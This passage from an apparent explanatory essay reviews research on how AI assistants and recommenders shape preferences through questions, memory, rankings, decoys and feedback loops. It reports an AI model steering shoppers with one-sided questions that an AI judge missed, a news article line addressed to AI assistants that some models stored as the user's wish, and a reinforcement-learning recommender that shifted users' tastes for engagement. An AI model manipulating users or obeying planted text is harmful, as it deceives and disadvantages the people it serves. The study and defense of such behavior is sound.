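| Second | 0.22, 0.68, 0.10 | 0.530 | 0.801 | Comfort | B |

Both users answer truthfully, and both get B. B is right for the second user but leaves the first about 0.24 worse off. Nobody asked the first user about sound, which matters more to them than the other two attributes together.

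The recommending software makes no mistake with the information it has. Suppose it starts by treating every combination of weights as equally likely, so that each attribute has an average weight of one third. A and B then score almost the same, at 0.633 and 0.639. If the user says comfort matters more than battery life, the average weights for sound, comfort and battery life become 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and B leads by 0.706 to 0.600. Both products score 6 on battery life, so it couldn't have helped to choose between them, and the comparison served only to raise the estimated weight for comfort. If the question had compared sound with comfort, the first user would have chosen sound, and A would have led by 0.717 to 0.539.

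Li then tested how far a seller could exploit this in 40 simulated choices between two products, one of which was sponsored. The products were chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents. An AI model, GPT-6 Sol, wrote the question under one of three instructions. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful trade-off. A mildly commercial version added that the platform benefited from the sponsored product but that the model should remain helpful. The third instruction was to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's. The model that made the recommendation received the user's answer but no information about which product was sponsored.

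The sponsored product was chosen 40% of the time when the questions were neutral. The mild instruction didn't change any choices. The deliberately one-sided question raised the share to 70%, leaving the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A simple formula that updated its estimate of the weights gave almost the same result, so the problem isn't limited to language models.

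No human shoppers took part. Li invented the weights, and a fixed rule produced each answer by comparing two of them. In every pair of products, one was strong on the first attribute, the other was strong on the second, and the two were equal on the third. Leaving out one attribute does a lot of damage with such pairs, and real products differ in less regular ways. The test shows that a commercial interest can have an effect through the question alone, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in shops. The result for the mild instruction is some evidence that telling a model who would profit isn't enough to make it ask one-sided questions.

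An auditor could easily miss the manipulation. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the one-sided exchanges and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, including five in which the shopper had lost more than 0.05. It did detect the problem when it rated whether the question had covered the relevant trade-off. Li reduced the average loss to 0.0008 by having the software ask just one more question, a neutral one, whenever its first recommendation might be badly wrong. Asking the neutral question first works just as well.

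### Selling the question

The maker of headphones B would gain from the question about comfort and battery life, and might pay for it. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) studies how a platform could sell such questions. In its example, a user asks about running shoes and is equally likely to be a beginner trail runner, an experienced trail runner, a beginner road runner or an experienced road runner. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50. It makes the sale to 90% of experienced trail runners, 30% of beginner trail runners and no road runners. Its rival sells road shoes and values a sale at $30. It makes the sale to 80% of beginner road runners and 40% of experienced road runners.

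If the platform asks nothing, showing the trail ad is worth $15 on average to its advertiser and the road ad only $9, so everyone sees trail shoes. Now suppose the platform offers a clickable suggestion, "I am looking for trail running shoes." Half the users click and see the trail ad, worth $30 for this group. The rest see the road ad, worth $18. The average rises to $24. A narrower suggestion, "I am an experienced trail runner", yields an average of only $20.25. The auction would choose the first suggestion, and road runners would also benefit because they would no longer see trail shoes.

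Users and advertisers happen to want the same question here, but the auction counts only the ads' value to advertisers. In this model, a question has value only if some answer changes which ad should win. Asking "Could your old shoes last another year?" might save many runners the price of a new pair. But if a yes reduced both ads' chances of success by the same proportion, the same ad would win either way, and the question would have no value in the model.

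Bhawalkar and colleagues recommend auctioning the question and the ad together. If the platform sells them separately, the total value of the ads can fall arbitrarily far below what a joint auction would achieve. They describe their work as theory and warn that letting advertisers steer a conversation calls for "utmost care", but the AI search company Perplexity has already shown users sponsored prompts in an experiment.

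### What being questioned does to people

The question did not change the weights of Li's simulated shoppers, but it might change people's. Häubl and Murray's shoppers came to care more about attributes that a tool had included, but they were filling in settings rather than having a conversation. To test the effect of conversations directly, researchers could have an assistant question one group but not another, then measure both groups' weights, ideally more than once. Recent experiments have used parts of this design.

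Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that an assistant's questions change how carefully people check the plans that follow. Their 180 participants each received an AI assistant's plans for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three plans broke a requirement that participants could read on the screen. In one case, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves and followed the answer, but proposed a lock that would arrive a week too late.

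People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the plans unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group, and spent 55 seconds reading each one instead of 81. They felt that the assistant understood their needs better, and they saw less need to double-check. They accepted more of the correct plans (76% versus 61%) but also more of the faulty ones (52% versus 39%). Part of the higher acceptance was justified, since the plans followed their answers and they made fewer requests based on personal taste. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a plan that fits.

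The extra tolerance was mostly for mistakes on topics the questions had covered. Participants accepted 60% of plans with a fault on those topics but only 43% of plans with a fault elsewhere, close to the 39% accepted by the group that had answered no questions. A shopper in the position of Li's first user might therefore examine the neglected attribute about as critically as usual, though even the group that had answered no questions accepted many faulty plans.

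Changes in what people care about are harder to find. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants completed a standard questionnaire about their values. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

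The conversations moved people's priorities toward personal interests, such as achievement, and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than reading did on a 1-to-6 scale. The shift was similar for all three models. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared. This is the closest match to the case where the laptop buyer's weights move from 0.6 to 0.5. The conversations also took several minutes longer than the reading, so the extra thinking time may explain some of the shift.

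People's decisions about money may be harder to change than their answers to a questionnaire. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. People found the chatbot's advice much more convincing than a human's. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The study can't rule out an effect of a few pounds. The chatbot also seldom tried to change anyone's mind. It endorsed what the user was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, and when it suggested an amount, the average was about the same as for human advisers.

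### How a remark becomes a standing preference

A shift that would otherwise fade by the next task does more harm if the assistant saves it. Assistants with memory write notes about the user and load them into later conversations, so people don't have to answer the same questions again. But a note can leave out the circumstances in which the user said something. Suppose our laptop buyer once asked for something cheap for a nephew, and the assistant saved "prefers cheap electronics". Months later the buyer wants a laptop for work, and the assistant relies on the note rather than asking, so it sets the weight on price at 0.8 instead of 0.6. A now scores 7.4 and C 7.2, so the assistant recommends A, although C is better by 0.6 points under the buyer's own weights.

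*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how such notes affect five inexpensive AI models, using 100 everyday questions about topics such as money, health and safety. In one version, the user mentioned during an unrelated chat, for example about organising a garage, that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Four of the models recorded this at least 99% of the time, and the fifth 78% of the time. GPT-6 Luna wrote that the user "gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult", without mentioning the conversation in which this came up.

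Four of the models then left out important information more often when answering later questions, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Some of that increase came from having had an earlier chat at all. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase, of 8 points.

Preferences about style had larger effects. Twenty of the questions were about choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With neutral memory, the models almost always laid out the trade-off, and they picked an option in no more than 3% of answers. Cahyono then added a stored preference for short, simple answers. In another version, the user asked for a summary of an online news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants, and some models saved that line as the user's own wish for very short answers without warnings.

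| Model | Decided for the user: stated preference for short answers | Decided for the user: planted preference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

DeepSeek and Gemini never decided for the user when the memory was neutral, but they saved the planted line every time. Claude Haiku never saved it, so models can avoid saving it. The stated preference raises a different problem, because the user did ask for brevity. When a parent of two young children asked whether to fly to Edinburgh or take the train, Gemini recommended the train in two sentences and gave no reason to fly. It treated a request for short answers as a reason to decide for the parent how the family would travel.

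AI models wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, and only one person, Cahyono, reviewed the scenarios. It is unknown whether human readers would make worse choices. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and stated a plan after reading each answer, the planted preference did not lead to more bad plans, perhaps because the model could fill gaps in the answers from its own knowledge.

Cahyono also tried having the model list the points the user must know before looking at the user's profile, then write a simple answer that included them. In a version that combined notes about anxiety and brevity with a request to keep it simple, this cut the share of answers that decided for the user from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek, from 40% to zero for Claude Haiku and from 35% to 5% for Gemini. Cahyono recommends that assistants let users see their notes and record where each one came from; for the laptop buyer,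 a note that said "wanted a cheap laptop for a nephew" would have been enough.

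## Menus: which options are shown, in what order, and which are added

Suppose a shop stocks 2,000 laptops. The software and the customer narrow these down to one in stages. Retrieval selects perhaps 300 candidates based on the search words, the stock list and the shop's records about the customer. Ranking then scores and sorts them. The page displays the first 20, each with a picture, a price and a line of description. The customer seriously considers three or four, called the consideration set, and buys one.

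The earlier the stage, the less the customer can check. At the moment of choice, they know a fair amount about each laptop in the consideration set. They could also have opened the others on the page, although the display limited which facts they saw without clicking. The ranking gives them an order but no scores, so they can't tell whether the top laptop beat the next one easily or narrowly, or whether the shop's profit margin decided it. They can't see what retrieval left out. If it skipped a laptop because the maker calls it a "notebook", they won't find it by scrolling and can't tell from the results that it exists.

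In practice, assistants narrow the options sharply. Netflix has about 7,000 titles in the United States, but most users who engage with its recommendations do so among the 25 at the top left of the home page, according to Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. Subscribers can search for anything else, but only if they know it's there. With chatbots, even more of the narrowing is hidden from users. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, asked an OpenAI model shopping questions through the developer interface, which reveals part of the search. The model's web search returned about 37 pages per question, and its answer cited about three.

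### What a high position does

People click more on products at the top of a list, but shops also put their best products there, so ordinary sales records can't show how much of the effect comes from position and how much from quality. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) could separate the two because Expedia had listed hotels in random order for about a third of the 166,036 searches in the data.

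When hotels were listed in random order, people were about six percentage points more likely to click on a hotel in the top five places than on a comparable hotel below twentieth place. That is a large advantage, since the average hotel on the page got a click about 4% of the time. For hotels in places 16 to 20, the advantage was less than one point. But once people had clicked on a hotel, its position made no measurable difference to whether they booked it.

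This suggests that a higher position makes people more likely to look at a hotel but doesn't make them like it more or change their preference weights. The comparison is imperfect because someone who scrolls to the thirtieth hotel and clicks on it has probably seen something attractive about it. That should raise bookings per click at the bottom of the list, so bookings per click could be the same throughout the list even if a high position makes people like a hotel slightly more. Clicks are also a rough measure of which hotels people considered. Expedia's list shows each hotel's price, stars and review score, and only 7% of searches included more than one click, so people did much of their comparing on the list itself.

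Under Expedia's own ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. They got more bookings per click because they were better hotels, but someone with only those data could have concluded that a high position persuades people to book.

Ursu also tested why people click less on hotels further down the list. They might assume that a lower hotel is worse, or they might stop looking. Expedia often reserved places 5, 11, 17 and 23 for ads offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. Such an ad pushes the hotels below it down a place but leaves their order intact, so it gives people no reason to think those hotels are worse. The hotels still got fewer clicks, which suggests that the effort of looking further deters people. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018) puts the average position effect at $1.92, lower than estimates from studies without random ordering.

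The data leave out people who clicked on nothing, and Expedia included a disproportionate number of searches that ended in a booking. Neither choice undermines the comparison between positions, but shoppers who left without clicking may respond to order differently.

### Whom the order serves

If order works by saving effort, a seller can use it to steer. Whether this hurts buyers depends on which products gain most from a high position, as Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, shows with two products. Product A is cheaper than B, and the site earns the same percentage on both. Write *p* for a product's price and Δ*d* for the extra sales it makes in first place rather than second. Moving B above A changes total revenue by

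Δ*R* = *p*(B) × Δ*d*(B) − *p*(A) × Δ*d*(A)

Suppose hotel A costs $100 and hotel B costs $150. If first place brings either hotel four extra bookings per hundred searches, it adds $400 for A or $600 for B, so the site gains $200 by putting B first instead of A. If first place brings A seven extra bookings and B only four, it adds $700 for A or $600 for B, so the site loses $100 by putting B first.

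Greminger found in the same Expedia data that cheaper hotels gain more from a high position. In simulations based on those data, rankings designed to maximise revenue raised it by up to 14.93% compared with random order. They also raised consumer welfare by up to 0.92%, close to the 0.98% from the ranking that was best for consumers. These welfare figures cover only people who looked at one or more hotels in detail. The size of the welfare gain also depends on the model and the baseline. Ursu's thesis estimated that ordering hotels by their value to consumers would nearly double consumer welfare. Revenue-maximising rankings serve consumers this well only if hotels pay the site similar commissions. If one chain pays twice the usual rate, the site has a reason to promote it that is unrelated to what shoppers want.

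One retailer's ranking algorithm seems to have aimed at both profit and benefit to shoppers. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (2023), by Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia, analyses a large randomised experiment that compared personalised rankings with bestseller lists. Shoppers who got the personalised rankings searched more and bought more. The researchers inferred the retailer's objectives from its rankings and found that the algorithm gave some weight to profit. They estimate that personalisation still increased consumer surplus, the difference between what purchases are worth to buyers and what they pay. This gain is relative to a bestseller list, so a ranking that gave no weight to profit might have served shoppers better still.

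An experiment for the UK government tested the two aims against each other. Human and Jones (2024), in *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, sent 8,009 people to a simulated shop with 432 pairs of headphones, 15 to a page. Participants first stated their budget and ranked features such as sound quality and noise cancellation by importance. The shop then ordered the headphones in one of four ways. A consumer-focused ranking followed the participant's answers. A commercial ranking took the answers into account but favoured more expensive products. An income-based ranking used household income instead of the answers, and the fourth ranking was random.

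| Ranking | Chose the pair that best fitted their answers | Average spending compared with that pair's price |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% | £15.60 less |
| Consumer-focused | 19% | £3.41 more |
| Commercial | 6.6% | £7.96 more |
| Income-based | 1.5% | £17.17 more |

People search very little, as the figure for random order shows. The best-fitting pair had a 15 in 432 chance (about 3.5%) of appearing on the first page. If nobody had looked further, at most 3.5% of participants could have chosen it, and 2.6% did.

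The consumer-focused ranking had an advantage, because its formula determined which pair counted as the best fit. But participants' reactions suggest that the formula captured something they wanted. Among those who saw the random order and chose another pair, 70% were willing to switch to the best-fitting one, even though it cost more. They weren't spending real money, however, so it was easy to agree.

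Human and Jones also added "sponsored" labels, platform recommendations and a sorting menu to some versions of the commercial ranking. None of these significantly changed what people chose or spent. A banner explaining that the order followed the shopper's own answers didn't either, but it appeared only above the consumer-focused ranking, where it was true and gave shoppers no reason to look elsewhere. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a warning above the commercial ranking would have helped.

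### A worse option that helps its neighbour

Adding a product that nobody buys can change which of the other products people prefer. Suppose a shop that sells laptops A (8 on price, 5 on battery life) and B (5 and 9) adds laptop E (5 and 7). E costs as much as B and has a worse battery, so B is clearly the better choice of the two, but A isn't clearly better than E because its battery is worse. E is a decoy that can make more people choose B, which marketing researchers call the attraction effect.

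Adding E could change the choice of the user who narrowly prefers A, even though E scores only 5.8 for that user and comes last. B and E differ only in battery life, so they are the easiest pair on the page to compare. If comparing them leads the user to think more about battery life and lowers the weight on price from 0.60 to 0.55, B beats A by 6.80 to 6.65.

Adding E can change sales a lot when many shoppers are close to switching between A and B. Suppose 100 shoppers have weights on price spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. If only A and B are offered, the 36 shoppers whose weight is below 0.57 buy B. If adding E lowers everyone's weight by 0.05, 61 buy B, even though nobody buys E.

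If the shoppers' weights and beliefs had stayed the same, a new option could only have taken buyers from A and B. A rise in B's share therefore means the menu changed how people evaluated the laptops. It may have changed a belief instead of a weight. For example, a shopper who doesn't know what batteries cost might conclude from seeing E, rightly or wrongly, that B's battery is unusually good for the money.

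Decoys can also change how software ranks options. For example, when the sliders are rescaled, the presence of the expensive laptop D can move B above A. In people, the effect can continue after the menu is gone, as it seems to have done for the computer buyers in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*.

A recommender system may build such menus without anybody planning it. Software that looks for products similar to B will find near-copies of B, some of them slightly worse at the same price. A system that learns from sales could also keep E on the page because revenue rises when E is shown, without identifying E as a decoy. The shop's staff would have trouble noticing E's effect, because E itself doesn't sell. They would have to compare B's sales on pages with and without E.

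The Expedia results suggest that decoys work less well in long lists, because a decoy works only if people see it alongside its neighbour, and few people who are shown a long list examine much of it. The computer buyers chose from small menus, where they could hardly miss the decoy, so their choices are better evidence about comparison pages than about lists of 30 hotels.

### One answer instead of a list

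A voice assistant that reads out one product takes the position effect to its extreme. On a screen, the user can glance at the runner-up, but with a voice assistant they have to ask for it and then remember the first offer while listening to the second.

Offering one product also wastes knowledge that only the user has. Suppose an assistant can't tell whether its user's weight on price is 0.7 or 0.4 and treats both as equally likely. Laptop A is worth 7.1 to a user with the higher weight and 6.2 to one with the lower. Laptop B is worth 6.2 and 7.4. If the assistant shows both laptops, the user picks the one they value more and gets 7.25 on average. If it shows only B, which has the higher average value, the user gets 6.8 on average. The half of users with the higher weight each lose 0.9 and never see the laptop they would have preferred.

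The assistant also learns less about the user's weights when it offers only B than when the user chooses between A and B, because accepting B alone shows only that the user preferred it to buying nothing or starting again.

Chatbots usually mention several products, but they differ in how strongly they recommend one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took 117 product questions that users had typed to chatbots. In September 2026 they put each question three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, which sometimes answers with an AI Overview. When asked which phone has the best camera, an AI Overview described the Oppo Find X9 Ultra as widely rated best, while ChatGPT gave the iPhone 17 Pro Max as its own "pick right now".

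| Answers that named a product | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called some product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Grouped products by category | 71% | 65% | 44% |
| Asked the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Overlap between repeated answers | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The overlap between two answers is the number of products they share, divided by the number of distinct products across the two. Two lists of five with two products in common have an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. ChatGPT's answers to the same question, a couple of hours apart, overlapped about as little as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

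A list that changes can still be a good one, since the questions were typically eight words long, the chatbot had no other information about the user, and several phones might suit such a user equally well. The auditors didn't assess the products or observe any buyers. But a firm personal recommendation such as "my pick" implies a settled judgement, which the repeated answers don't support. A user who buys the recommended phone has no way to know that the chatbot might have listed a different one later the same day. Most answers included a question for the user, and replying might have produced a steadier and better-fitting list, but the auditors recorded only the first answer.

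### Options that widen the choice

Menus can also add options that the user would never have found. In the laptop example, the assistant added C, and the user gained 0.6 points without any change in weights. *How Do Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products* (2023) reports a randomised field experiment with a system that recommended products based on what other customers bought or viewed together. Recommendations led people to products that were cheaper, fitted their tastes better, or both. They also increased purchases, and finding better products explained more of the increase than easier navigation or extra product information did. The study measured taste using the recommender's own scores, which makes the evidence on fit, but not on price, partly circular.

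A recommendation does more than show someone an option. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tried to separate its effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't host them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the site would have recommended most highly and randomly split them into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It withheld the second from recommendation, but surveys brought some of those films to mind by asking users what they expected of them. The third group served as a control.

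Over six months, people watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the films that only the surveys had mentioned, and 3.0% of the recommended ones. Bringing a film to mind therefore accounted for a small part of the recommendations' effect. Most of the rest seems to come from the information they gave people about how much they would like the film. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), a later paper on the experiment, reports that this information mattered more than getting people to consider more films, especially for less experienced users.

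The split may understate the value of being on the menu, though. A survey question is a weaker reminder than a film on the home page, and a recommendation also makes the film's details easier to reach. Users were 4.5 percentage points more likely to visit the details page of a recommended film than that of a control film, while films in the surveys got no extra visits.

Zielnicki and colleagues make a related division for Netflix, using a statistical model of two million users. They compare a user to whom Netflix recommends a title with an average user to whom it doesn't, and split the difference in their chances of watching it into three parts. Selection, the first user's greater interest in the title to begin with, accounts for 51.3%. Exposure, the effect a recommendation would have on an average user, accounts for 6.8%. Targeting, the extra effect on people whom Netflix chose well, accounts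 for the remaining 41.9%.

If a title matched these averages exactly and 1 in 1,000 average users would watch it without a recommendation, recommending it to them would raise that to 3 in 1,000. Among the users to whom Netflix does recommend it, about 30 in 1,000 would watch. Of those 29 extra viewers per 1,000, roughly 15 come from selection, 2 from exposure and 12 from targeting. Crediting the recommendation with all 29 would overstate its effect by a factor of two.

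We would expect targeting if Netflix were finding people their own equivalent of laptop C. Moderately popular titles benefit most, since people already know about blockbusters and very obscure titles suit few people. According to the model, recommending only what is popular would cut viewing by 12%, and returning to matrix factorisation, which Netflix used about ten years earlier, would cut it by 4%. The model's predictions of how viewing shifts between titles matched a randomised test fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86. But people can watch something without being glad they did, and the researchers decline to quantify the benefit to users. Most of them worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

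A new option can also change later preferences once the user has lived with it. Suppose the laptop buyer takes C, enjoys leaving the charger at home, and gives battery life a weight of 0.5 the next time. The menu changed the weights only indirectly, through the buyer's experience after the purchase. The buyer's taste may have changed, or the buyer may have discovered a taste they already had. Aridor and colleagues take the second view in their theory, where each film has a fixed quality for each person and watching one film teaches people how much they would like similar ones. They found evidence of such learning from films that people watched, but none from recommendations alone.

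Either way, the new weights don't show that the earlier choice was a mistake, since the buyer had never owned a laptop with a battery like C's. They also don't show that the experience with C was the only one worth having. If the menu had included a very light laptop, the same buyer might have learned to care about lightness instead.

### More variety for each person, less in total

When an assistant adds options for everybody, each person's variety can rise while total demand concentrates on fewer products. Suppose five people each have a different favourite coffee and buy only that one, four times each. A recommender then suggests the same sixth coffee to all of them, and each switches half of their purchases to it. Each person now drinks two coffees instead of one, but the bestseller's share of sales has risen from 20% (4 of 20 purchases) to 50% (10 of 20).

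This seems to happen in real shops. Lee and Hosanagar (2017) ran a randomised field experiment on an online retail site, reported in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* According to the summary in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), recommendations based on similar customers' behaviour increased the variety of what individuals bought but reduced the variety across all customers combined.

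Barlacchi and colleagues' own simulation started from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and extended them by two years. They set an adoption rate, which determined how often a simulated shopper picked from 20 recommendations instead of choosing alone. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 as they concentrate. For total sales of the six coffees, the coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.33.

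As adoption rose from zero to 100%, the average coefficient for individuals fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the algorithm. Most of the algorithms made total demand more concentrated, by up to 28%. NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm, increased individual variety the most and left total demand about as concentrated as it was without recommendations, so more variety for individuals doesn't have to come with more concentrated demand overall. The "items" were product categories such as vitamins, so simulated shoppers who converged on a category might still have bought different brands.

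The results for individuals also need careful reading, because the coefficient covers only items that the person has bought. It measures how evenly they divide their purchases among those items, not how many items they try. Someone who buys only one kind of coffee scores 0, as if their purchases were perfectly varied. If they buy it nine times and another kind once, the score rises to 0.4, as if their variety had fallen. The five coffee drinkers score 0 both before and after the recommender arrives.

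*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, used eight algorithms and added a second dataset, from the music site Last.fm. On the Amazon data, an algorithm called SpectralCF raised the coefficient for total demand from 0.71 with no reliance on recommendations to 0.95 with full reliance. On Last.fm, the coefficient changed much less. After two simulated years, Last.fm listeners who relied more on recommendations divided their listening more evenly. On Amazon that difference was slight, and with some algorithms it appeared only at high adoption rates.

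The 2026 paper then followed the simulated users month by month and found that individual consumption grew steadily less even at any given adoption rate. It concludes that the apparent gain in individual variety is an illusion and that the feedback loop narrows what people consume. The simulation doesn't establish this, because the decline occurred at every adoption rate tested, including zero, when nobody follows a recommendation.

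Something else in the model must be producing at least part of the decline, most likely the rule for unassisted choices. When a simulated person chooses alone, 40% of the options they consider are their own past favourites and 40% are current bestsellers, which will narrow their habits even without recommendations. The simulation does show that people who rely more on recommendations can start with more varied habits and still see them narrow.

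How much a recommender concentrates demand also depends heavily on what it replaces. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that Netflix viewing would be less diverse if the company went back to its older method or recommended whatever was popular. A personalised list can spread demand more widely than a bestseller list but less widely than people finding things for themselves. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT's inconsistency may do some good, because recommending different phones to people who ask the same question would concentrate demand less.

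A shopper may not notice that recommendations are concentrated on popular products, since a popular product can also be the right one for them. The harm tends to come later and fall on people with unusual tastes. If a repairable laptop drops out of nearly everybody's first 20 results, its maker may stop producing it, and then even an assistant that accurately predicts what its user wants will be unable to offer it.

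## Predicting preferences from behaviour

A recommender that predicts what its users want computes the same kind of weighted sum as the laptop page. It has a list of numbers for each user and another for each item. The software sets these numbers itself, starting with arbitrary values and adjusting them until the sums match what people have done.

Suppose a film site keeps two numbers per user and two per film. A user has (1.0, 0.5) and a film has (2.0, 1.0), so the predicted rating is

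1.0 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.5

The user watches the film and gives it a 4, 1.5 more than predicted. The software multiplies this error by the film's numbers and adds a tenth of the result, (0.30, 0.15), to the user's numbers. They become (1.30, 0.65), and the prediction for the same film rises to 3.25. The prediction for a second film, with numbers (0.5, 3.0), also rises, from 2.0 to 2.6, although the user has never rated it.

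The software adjusts the films' numbers in the same way, using the ratings of everyone who has watched them, so other people's behaviour also affects what the site predicts for this user. To predict a click instead of a rating, the software converts the sum into a probability.

Large systems use far longer lists, which neural networks compute from a user's history. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* describes how X finds posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow. One network turns the user's features and past engagement into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose lists give the highest products with the user's list. The numbers don't have names, so a user who disagrees with a prediction can't adjust them directly and can only behave differently and wait for them to change.

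### What feeds optimise

X published the code behind its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In xAI's documentation, *X algorithm*, a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of these probabilities. Twitter's earlier formula had the same form, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

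A post's score depends on the user's behaviour, which determines the probability of each response, and on the weights the company chooses for those responses. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10 (these weights are invented). A user has a 10% chance of liking a calm post and a 1% chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An infuriating post has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 and ranks first. If a reply counted for only 2, the calm post would rank first, by 0.12 to 0.10.

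Every probability in this example can be correct even if the user would rather see the calm post. Similarly, Twitter's users did not prefer the political posts that its engagement ranking selected. Platforms rely on engagement anyway because people produce it constantly and without effort. But a click may be a mistake, and a model trained on clicks will repeat that mistake in its predictions.

### The feedback loop

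A toy model shows how the feedback loop between predictions and behaviour can amplify a mild preference. A site offers topics A and B, and a user's taste for A is 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for B. The site shows each topic in proportion to the square of the user's taste for it:

share of A = 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 69%

After each round, the user's taste moves a tenth of the way toward the share of A on display. In the first round it moves from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.692 − 0.6), or 0.609.

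| What the site does | Round | Taste for A before | Share of A shown | Taste for A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows topics in proportion to squared taste | 1 | 0.600 | 69.2% | 0.609 |
| | 2 | 0.609 | 70.9% | 0.619 |
| Shows topics in proportion to taste | 1 | 0.600 | 60.0% | 0.600 |
| | 2 | 0.600 | 60.0% | 0.600 |

With the squared rule, the taste for A reaches 0.72 after ten rounds and 0.86 after twenty. A second user's taste starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.14 over the same twenty rounds, so the gap between the two users grows from 0.2 to 0.72. With the proportional rule, neither user's taste changes.

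The drift happens only if the site exaggerates the user's taste and that taste follows what the site shows. The first condition is common, since a ranking that always puts the highest score on top exaggerates even more than the squared rule does. The second is an assumption. People also get tired of things, and if seeing more of A made the user want less of it, the loop would correct itself.

A loop can also distort the site's estimate without changing the user's taste. Suppose that taste stays at 0.6, and the user clicks on 60% of the A videos they see and 40% of the B videos. If 69% of the videos they see are about A, 77% of their clicks will be on A. A site that treats the share of clicks as the user's taste will raise its estimate from 0.6 to 0.77 and show even more of A. Dividing the clicks on each topic by the number of times the site showed it recovers the correct 0.6. From the outside,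 this loop looks like one that changes the user's taste, because in both the feed fills up with A and the user clicks on more of it.

### When changing the user pays

So far, any change in taste has been a side effect of showing people what they already like. When a system is trained to maximise its results over a longer period, training selects whatever sequence of recommendations earns the most, which may be one that changes people's tastes. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) makes the general point that software benefits from steering users when its reward depends on what they do.

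In the toy model, suppose the site shows only one topic per round. Topic A earns an amount equal to the user's taste for it. Topic B has longer videos with more advertising, so it earns 1.4 times the user's taste for it.

| Round | Earnings from showing only A | Earnings from showing only B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.676 | 0.720 |
| Total | 1.916 | 1.924 |

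A system that compares the options one round at a time shows A, because 0.600 is more than 0.560, but one that compares totals over three rounds shows B. By the third round, the user's taste for B has risen from 0.4 to 0.51, so the user, who at first preferred A, now slightly prefers B.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated preference shifts in users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. Users with tastes in certain directions chose less randomly, so the system could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, while another used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to maximise total engagement over ten steps. The long-term recommender shifted users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-term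 one did the same to a lesser degree.

Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users had chosen against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
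| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

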